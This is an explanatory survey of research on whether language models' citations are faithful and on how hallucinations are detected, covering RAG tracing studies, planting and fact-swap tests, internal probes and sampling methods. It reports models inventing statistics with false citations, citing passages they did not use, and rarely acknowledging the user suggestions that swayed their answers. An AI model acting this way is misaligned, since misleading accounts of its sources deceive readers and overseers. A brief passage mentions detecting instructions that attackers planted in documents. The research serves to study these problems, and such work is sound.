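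Suppose a researcher's notes cite source 4 for a company's revenue and source 7 for its number of employees. If the orchestrator puts both figures in one sentence and cites only source 7, the sentence is accurate but its citation is incomplete. If the orchestrator changes the revenue figure, it has hallucinated.

To find where an error in the report began, the study starts with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence matches its input, the study next checks the agent that wrote that input, and so on until it finds a mistake. It used three systems that led the open-source ranking on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, with 20 tasks for each.

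| System | Citation recall | Orchestrator sentences with a mistake | Report errors traced to orchestrator | Report errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 30.9% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 16.8% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the errors in the final report were lost or incomplete citations. The orchestrator had the information but did not carry its source over properly. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes, which readers could not check, instead of the web pages behind them. In Buchmann and Gurevych's terms, these are mostly citation failures, and tracking sources better could fix many of them without changing the text.

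TrajectoryKit had the opposite problem. Its orchestrator often made up precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. TrajectoryKit was still competitive with MS-Agent on DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so a report can score well even when almost none of its claims are adequately supported.

TrajectoryKit uses OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b for every agent, while the other two systems use stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains the difference in errors better than system design does, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

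Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the excerpts taken from single pages had a fault, compared with 62.0% of the sentences that summarised all the results of a search and 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes. But only 14.8% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports traced back to the researchers, partly because much of what they write never reaches the report, and partly because the method traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore probably overstates how many errors a perfect orchestrator would prevent.

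The automated verdicts matched the human labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. Choosing among the six labels is harder than making a yes-or-no judgment.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on the 50 English tasks. In one, the orchestrator received excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. In the other, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports.

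The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a larger test might show a smaller effect. The higher precision with original excerpts is stronger evidence, and it makes sense given how many mistakes the researchers' notes contained. After either change, about 30% of the claims that needed support still lacked it.

### Newer models

All of these tests came out before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model and later revised it to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), published on 4 September. OpenAI also revised the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

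Both versions show a large improvement. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first and nearly five times in the second. These rates can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 38.2% on HalluHard, because HalluHard's subjects were chosen to be difficult and a claim counted as hallucinated if its citation failed.

A lower hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee better citations. In a May test by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.9 points higher on support than Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points lower than GPT-5.2.

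## Did the model use the source it cites?

A source can fully support a claim even if the model never used it. Suppose someone asks a RAG system for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from there, or it may have answered from its parametric knowledge and then cited a matching document, and the output would be the same either way.

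Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to explain *post-rationalization*, which means answering first and then attaching a citation to a passage that looks suitable. They call the citation of a document *a* for a statement *s* faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* was among the documents in the model's input;
- *a* supports *s*;
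- *a* causally affected the model's production of *s*.

The citation of document 1 meets the first two conditions regardless of how the model arrived at "Berlin". It meets the third only if the model used the document. A model that post-rationalizes could also cite document 2 only because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would fail the second condition as well as the third.

The third condition is hard to test. We usually say that one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. But a model that already knows the capital of Germany will answer "Berlin" even if we delete document 1, so deleting the document doesn't show whether the model used it when it was available.

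Wallat and colleagues suggest two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the model should keep the same citation as long as its answer stays the same.

### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested the second expectation on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, citing from five Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. They asked the question again with the altered passage in the input.

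The phrase alone gives no information about the question, so a model that chose citations by content would have no reason to cite the altered passage. Command R+ still cited that passage in 12% of cases when the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, 57% when it was in a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when it was in a document that the first answer had cited for something else. The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases in which the model repeated the phrase in its new answer. It repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases across the three conditions.

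The abstract overstates the result when it reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often a phrase planted in a document on the right topic led the model to cite that document, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The altered passages did not support the claims, so the test directly detects only *wrong* citations. The idea that the model chooses some of its correct citations in the same way is an inference.

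The model may also have taken its answer from the passage it originally cited, which was normally still in the input. The test shows how the model picks a citation, but not where the answer came from. Cohere's standard prompt may have contributed to the result, because it has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them.

### A control for the planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

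Their main improvement was to subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

Subtracting the rate without planting matters most when the planted words go into a passage that the first answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because they were cited, so if we count a citation anywhere in the answer, the rate without planting is 100%. The raw rate with planting is 79% to 90%, so the attributable rate is negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. The high raw rate comes from how they selected the passages and isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

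Counting only citations attached to the sentence the words came from gave an attributable rate of 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage. They describe looking for citations of the planted phrase itself, so the artefact may not affect their figure, but they did not run the control.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses passages that the search returned but the first answer did not cite. The table shows the attributable rates on four question sets for Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

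| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the original model's rate on them as about one citation in seven, but the counts add up to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its lower rates.

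Without the planted words, the rate on this measure is zero by definition, because removing them restores the original input and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control therefore can't show whether *any* four extra words would have moved some of the citations. Appending unrelated words would test this.

Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a flagged citation might have an innocent explanation. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain planted words from the answer. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It does not fit the Ledger case well, because "Heath Ledger plays the" leaves out the character he plays.

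The three agents learned to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. All three were rewarded for reaching the right final answer, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None became measurably more faithful than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase of 3 points on RAGTruth. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so smaller improvements remain possible.

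We would expect this result, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited. But it applies only to answers based on five fixed passages. The agents could not run their own searches, as they had in training. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. If it declined the questions that were hardest to cite for, its citation results would look better than they should.

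### Changing a fact in the documents

Altering the cited information gives more direct evidence about where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original one.

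When the year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, the model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967 and cited the passages. But when a date for the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

Across six open models, the share of classifiable answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Larger models may answer from memory more often because they remember more, but a trend within one family of small models is weak evidence about frontier models.

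The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the number. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 8.5% for dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% for dates moved by 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting an impossible date is good behaviour and that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The smaller changes therefore give the better estimate.

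Small oversights can also distort the results. In the first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still take "2016" from the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have answered from memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The largest Qwen model often flagged the changes. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. In about a quarter of all cases, it gave both numbers and cast doubt on the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

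They also ran an automated entailment checker, which could not distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They argue that no such checker could, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true in ordinary use, but in the experiment they had removed the original number from every passage, so a good checker should have found that the cited passage did not support an answer from memory. The result therefore also shows a weakness in the checker they used.

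The test uses passages altered to contradict the model's memory. In ordinary use the two usually agree, as they do about Berlin. A model that follows an altered passage might still answer from memory when the two agree, so the rates don't measure what share of everyday citations are unfaithful.

### What triggers a citation inside a model

When a model's memory and the document agree, the output doesn't show which one the model used, so some researchers look inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B determines whether it adds a citation. In one of their prompts, the document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the instructions tell the model to cite the document only if it is relevant. They ran each question twice, once with the relevant document and once with an unrelated sentence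 of the same structure.

They then used *activation patching*, which copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how much more strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. If *D* is this difference in preference, the score for copying a component from the relevant run into the unrelated one is

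score = (*D*_patched − *D*_unrelated) / (*D*_relevant − *D*_unrelated)

A score of 1 means that this one component restored the model's full tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The process seems to start by matching names. An early layer changes the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the effect carries over to the same word in the question. Patching the activity at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no head could produce a citation alone. Later layers combine these signals and raise the probability of the bracket.

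The researchers could also control the behaviour. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations in their simple setting, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

van Dort and Heuss had expected the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to the decision to cite. It was not among the most decisive parts. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, it could cite a document because the document mentions the right country, whether or not the answer came from it. This would also help explain why a few planted words can move a citation.

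The evidence for this is limited. The experiments used one small model, usually with one document, and did not trace how it produces the answer, so they could not show whether the two processes overlap. The unrelated sentences also seem to have been about different subjects, so the model could have recognised the relevant document just by matching the name "Uganda". Testing it with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether it checks for more than the name.

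*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds that models use different internal mechanisms to answer from memory and to answer from a supplied text. When a model uses the text, a small set of attention heads points to the part that contains the answer, even though the heads were not trained to do so. A developer could perhaps take citations from those heads instead of asking the model to write them.

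### Removing parts of the input

Another approach ignores the citations that the model writes and measures which parts of the input affected its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing random sets of sentences. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to its original statement, and let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* is still in the input and 0 if it is not. After many random removals, ContextCite fits the equation

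log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributed to the statement. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of trials small. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for an input of 98 sentences, and two of the sentences accounted for most of the answer.

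ContextCite can trace a claim to a sentence the model misread, which a search for supporting passages would miss. The sentence doesn't support the claim, but removing it still lowers the claim's probability. ContextCite also finds instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In tests of two kinds of attack, it ranked the planted instruction as the most influential part of the input more than 95% of the time.

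Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite mainly by how well it predicts the effect of removing text, which doesn't show that it can tell whether an answer came from the text or from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this with their altered passages. Their score is the probability that a method ranks a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The test included only 35 answers from memory, but a method that performed strongly would be unlikely to score this low.

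The likely reason is redundancy. If two documents name Berlin as the capital, removing one has little effect on the answer because the other remains. ContextCite partly avoids this problem because its random trials sometimes remove both. But no trial removes what the model learned in training, so a document can seem unimportant even if the model took the answer from it.

Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. This scored 0.79 on average across the six models. However, it mostly detected whether the model could already produce the original number without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The method was also too inaccurate to use for warnings, since at least 55% of the flags were wrong whatever share of claims they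 flagged.

### Reading the source from a model's internal state

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Brink and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an answer comes from memory or from the supplied text. To label their training examples, they tested which names a model could recall without seeing a passage. If it could recall a name, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the text.

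On new examples of this kind, the best probes for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 0.95 to 0.96 out of 1. A simpler version was right 92% to 99% of the time on two other sets of questions. Only one of those sets included passages, so a probe might have scored well by detecting whether a passage was present. Brink and colleagues ruled this out by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of those answers to memory.

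A harder test used irrelevant passages that contained the answer's exact words. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex one fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Post-rationalization involves the same kind of superficial match, so the probes are least reliable at detecting the problem they are most needed for. Classifiers given only the text, not the model's activity, also scored 0.65 to 0.68 on the original examples, so the wording alone revealed some of the labels.

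When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models prefer the passage. They may be right, but nobody knows the correct labels for these cases, which include the Berlin example, so the figure can't confirm that the probe is accurate on them. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity and a new probe for each model, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

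### Training models to report what they used

Models could also learn to report what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line, either naming any supplied information the answer depended on or writing "none". In the main test, a user suggested an answer but said they were unsure.

To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers ran the question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They excluded the remaining cases.

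The table shows how often models credited the suggestion on 1,708 questions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of how often a model credits suggestions that influenced it and how often it leaves out those that didn't. GPT-5.5 scores (55% + 77%) / 2, or 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
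| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the 11 frontier models scored above 0.66. Most models' output rarely mentioned that a suggestion had changed the answer. These results concern suggestions from users, and a model's output might reflect its use of retrieved documents more accurately.

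Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses. They kept each response's reasoning and answer and corrected only the last line. The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. On a smaller test set, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, its accuracy there was 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50, so this training did not help users who see only the final answer.

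The skill carried over to some new material. On science questions with passages supporting a wrong answer, the trained model scored 0.77 to 0.84, up from 0.66. Performance was worse when several sources competed. When another AI's answer had determined the response but the input also contained a conflicting source, the trained Qwen models credited the other AI only 8% to 9% of the time. This weakness could matter for RAG systems, which usually supply several documents.

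These reports can't replace citations. Under the study's definition, a document is non-influential if it confirms the answer the model would have given without it, so the correct report for the Berlin answer would be "none". A reader who wants to check that answer still needs document 1. A system could give both a citation for the evidence and a separate line listing any documents that changed the answer.

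### Unfaithful citations and hallucination

Whether a model used the source it cites does not determine whether its claim is true. The model that wrongly dated the first iPhone to 1967 had used the passages it cited, and they supported its answer.

A citation is also not evidence that the model relied on the source. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B attached citations to all 35 of its answers from memory and to 96% of its answers from the passages, so a reader could not have told the two apart by looking for a citation.

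Whether an unfaithful citation is a hallucination depends on what the citation means. If it means only that the source supports the claim, the Berlin citation is true. If the system labels its links "sources used for this answer", the citation also means that the model used the source to produce the answer, which may be false.

Relying on the wrong source can also make an answer more likely to be false. Brink and colleagues looked at questions that their models could not answer without a passage. When the probe indicated that a model had used its memory anyway, errors were about 30% more common. When a model should have used its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more common. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

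Citing a source the model didn't use is most dangerous when the source has changed since the model was trained. Suppose an airline shortens its deadline for refund claims from 90 days to 30. A chatbot retrieves the new policy but answers "90 days" from memory and cites the policy page. Customers who open the page will find the error, but those who assume the chatbot used it may miss the deadline.

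## Can a hallucination be detected without consulting a source?

Checking a claim against a source requires a search, an accessible page, and a person or program to read it. Looking for signs of error in the model itself would take less work. A model that lacks a fact often guesses, and its guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next. One approach is therefore to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Another is to look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Both approaches catch many invented details, but neither can show that a source supports a claim.

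### Comparing several answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", the model will almost always write "footballer", since its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely.

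Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this difference to build an early hallucination detector. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then sample 20 more versions of each at random. In the most accurate variant, ChatGPT compared each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples, giving a "yes" (scored 0) if the sample supported the sentence and a "no" (scored 1) if it did not. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples do not support scores 0.75.

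Human annotators marked 73% of GPT-3's sentences as at least partly false. Scores based on disagreement between samples had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings of whole passages, compared with at most 0.58 for scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. For a model that was wrong this often, disagreement between samples was almost as informative as a short reference text.

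The method requires a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so 20 samples required 160 comparisons per passage. Using only four samples lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This way, answers that differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", count as the same. They aim to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D).

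The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability *p*ᵢ of each group *i*. The standard version uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the ten answers, so it needs only the text, and it performs about as well.
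4. Calculate the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers are spread across meanings:

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose we ask a model ten times which university awarded Adam Kalai's doctorate, and it answers Harvard five times, MIT three times and Carnegie Mellon twice. The three groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

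A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A score of 1.03 suggests that the model is guessing, but it does not show which answer is right, and here the right answer, Carnegie Mellon, is in the smallest group.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They scored each detector by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 for guessing). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

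The grouping step can go wrong. When some of a model's answers gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 and others gave just "1998", the method put them in separate groups because the year does not entail the exact date. This made the entropy high even though the answers were compatible.

Long answers need extra steps because one sampled biography might cover the person's family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

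Sampling methods did much worse in a newer comparison. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers when the question is rephrased, reached 0.825 in its best run, though a typical run may score lower. This supports Alansari and Luqman's view that detectors should combine several methods. The two tests used different questions, so the lower figure for semantic entropy shows that an AUC from one benchmark may not carry over to another, not that the method has become less effective.

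### Asking who wrote the cited work

References are a convenient case for sampling because a real paper has a fixed list of authors. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had models suggest five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. A web search for the exact titles found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's suggestions. In three separate sessions, the researchers then asked the model that had produced each title who wrote it, and had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.

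When asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", a language model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The lists share no names, which suggests that the title is invented. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea for this check from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because witnesses can easily agree on a "yes".

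For GPT-4, comparing the authors it named gave an AUC of 0.878. Asking it ten times whether the reference existed did about as well, with an AUC of 0.887 for one of three wordings. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about the authors worked better than asking directly whether the reference existed. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model but was still ineffective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

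The method fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman each time, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also flag a real paper as invented when the model can't recall its authors. This is probably common for obscure papers, since models get author names wrong more often than any other part of a reference.

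A simpler check is to ask the model for the whole reading list again and keep the references that recur. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested this on ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. References that appeared in only one of three runs matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between models was also a good sign, with match rates of 16.5% for references that only one model gave and 95.6% for those that three or more gave.

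These figures make one-off references look worse than they are. The study required a close match to a database record, and 58% of the references it counted as hallucinated fell just short. A model with web search checked 75 of these near matches and found that 71 were real. So most of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers with some details wrong, and a reader who kept only recurring references would discard many of them. The study also left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so it doesn't show how well repetition identifies real references in their output.

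### Reading the model's internal activity

Sampling takes several times as much computation as a single answer. A *probe*, a small classifier that can also help tell memory from supplied text, uses only the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as each word appears (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

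Training required labelled examples, so five open models wrote long answers to requests for detailed facts, including biographies, legal cases and lists of references. Claude Sonnet 4 then used web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. The full training set had about 25,000 answers, including some short answers to trivia questions.

The simplest probe takes the list of numbers **h** that represents a token in one of the model's last layers and calculates

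*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only one part is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. A stronger version, the *LoRA probe*, also adds a small number of trainable weights to the model itself.

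The table gives the AUC for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had no training on the medical or mathematical questions.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result on mathematics is surprising because a solution can be wrong without containing an invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes detect a more general sign of error. The probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Those trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

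A probe with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. When set to flag 10% of the genuine items in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented, it would flag about 14 invented items and 8 genuine ones, and miss the other 6 or so invented ones.

The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test on Wikipedia text with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Labelling errors may therefore account for some of the probe's apparent mistakes, and for some of its apparent successes if it learned to reproduce them.

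Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain. Without it, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA's questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping an answer whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for most uses.

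Researchers can't probe a closed model directly, but they can partly get around this by feeding its text to an open model that has a probe. In tests among the five open models, a probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on text from its own model. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise what is true. A small open model may therefore be a poor monitor for a frontier model.

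### Probes for each part of a reference

A probe trained to detect errors in one part of a reference, such as the title, may be useless for another, such as the authors. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on the titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs that Qwen2.5-32B generated. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part it was trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others, which is close to guessing.

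This seems to conflict with the transfer to mathematics that Obeso and colleagues found. One possible reason is that they trained each probe on many kinds of detail at once, so it had to learn something the errors have in common. A probe trained only on years can do well by learning which years are usually wrong.

The results for individual layers fit this explanation. The probe for years already scored 0.83 in the second layer that Chen and colleagues plot, out of 64, and declined to 0.79 near the end. Early layers mostly represent the text itself, so the probe may be picking up the year as written rather than whether the model recalls the paper.

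A classifier can often detect hallucinated references from their text alone, without access to the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* trained one on features such as the number of authors and the year, and it scored 0.876. Hallucinated references listed fewer authors, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. For models the classifier had not seen in training, the average score was 0.834, with a low of 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. The two studies used different references, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But before concluding that a citation probe detects the model's knowledge, researchers should test whether a text-only classifier does equally well on the same references.

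### Errors that stay the same

If the model in the Kalai example had answered "Harvard" all ten times, its semantic entropy would have been zero and the answer would still have been wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error *self-consistent* if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer.

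As Qwen and Llama models grew to about 70 billion parameters, their inconsistent errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues did not test frontier models, but if this trend continues in them, sampling will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

The table shows the AUC of three detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

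| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy had to fail in the second column because the researchers selected those errors for having no variation in meaning. The fall in the probe's score is more informative because this selection didn't guarantee it. It suggests that a model's internal activity for a consistent error looks more like its activity for a correct answer than its activity for other errors does.

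Adding a second model helped because different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Much of the benefit may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Tan and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama to check a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama's probe scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen's probe.

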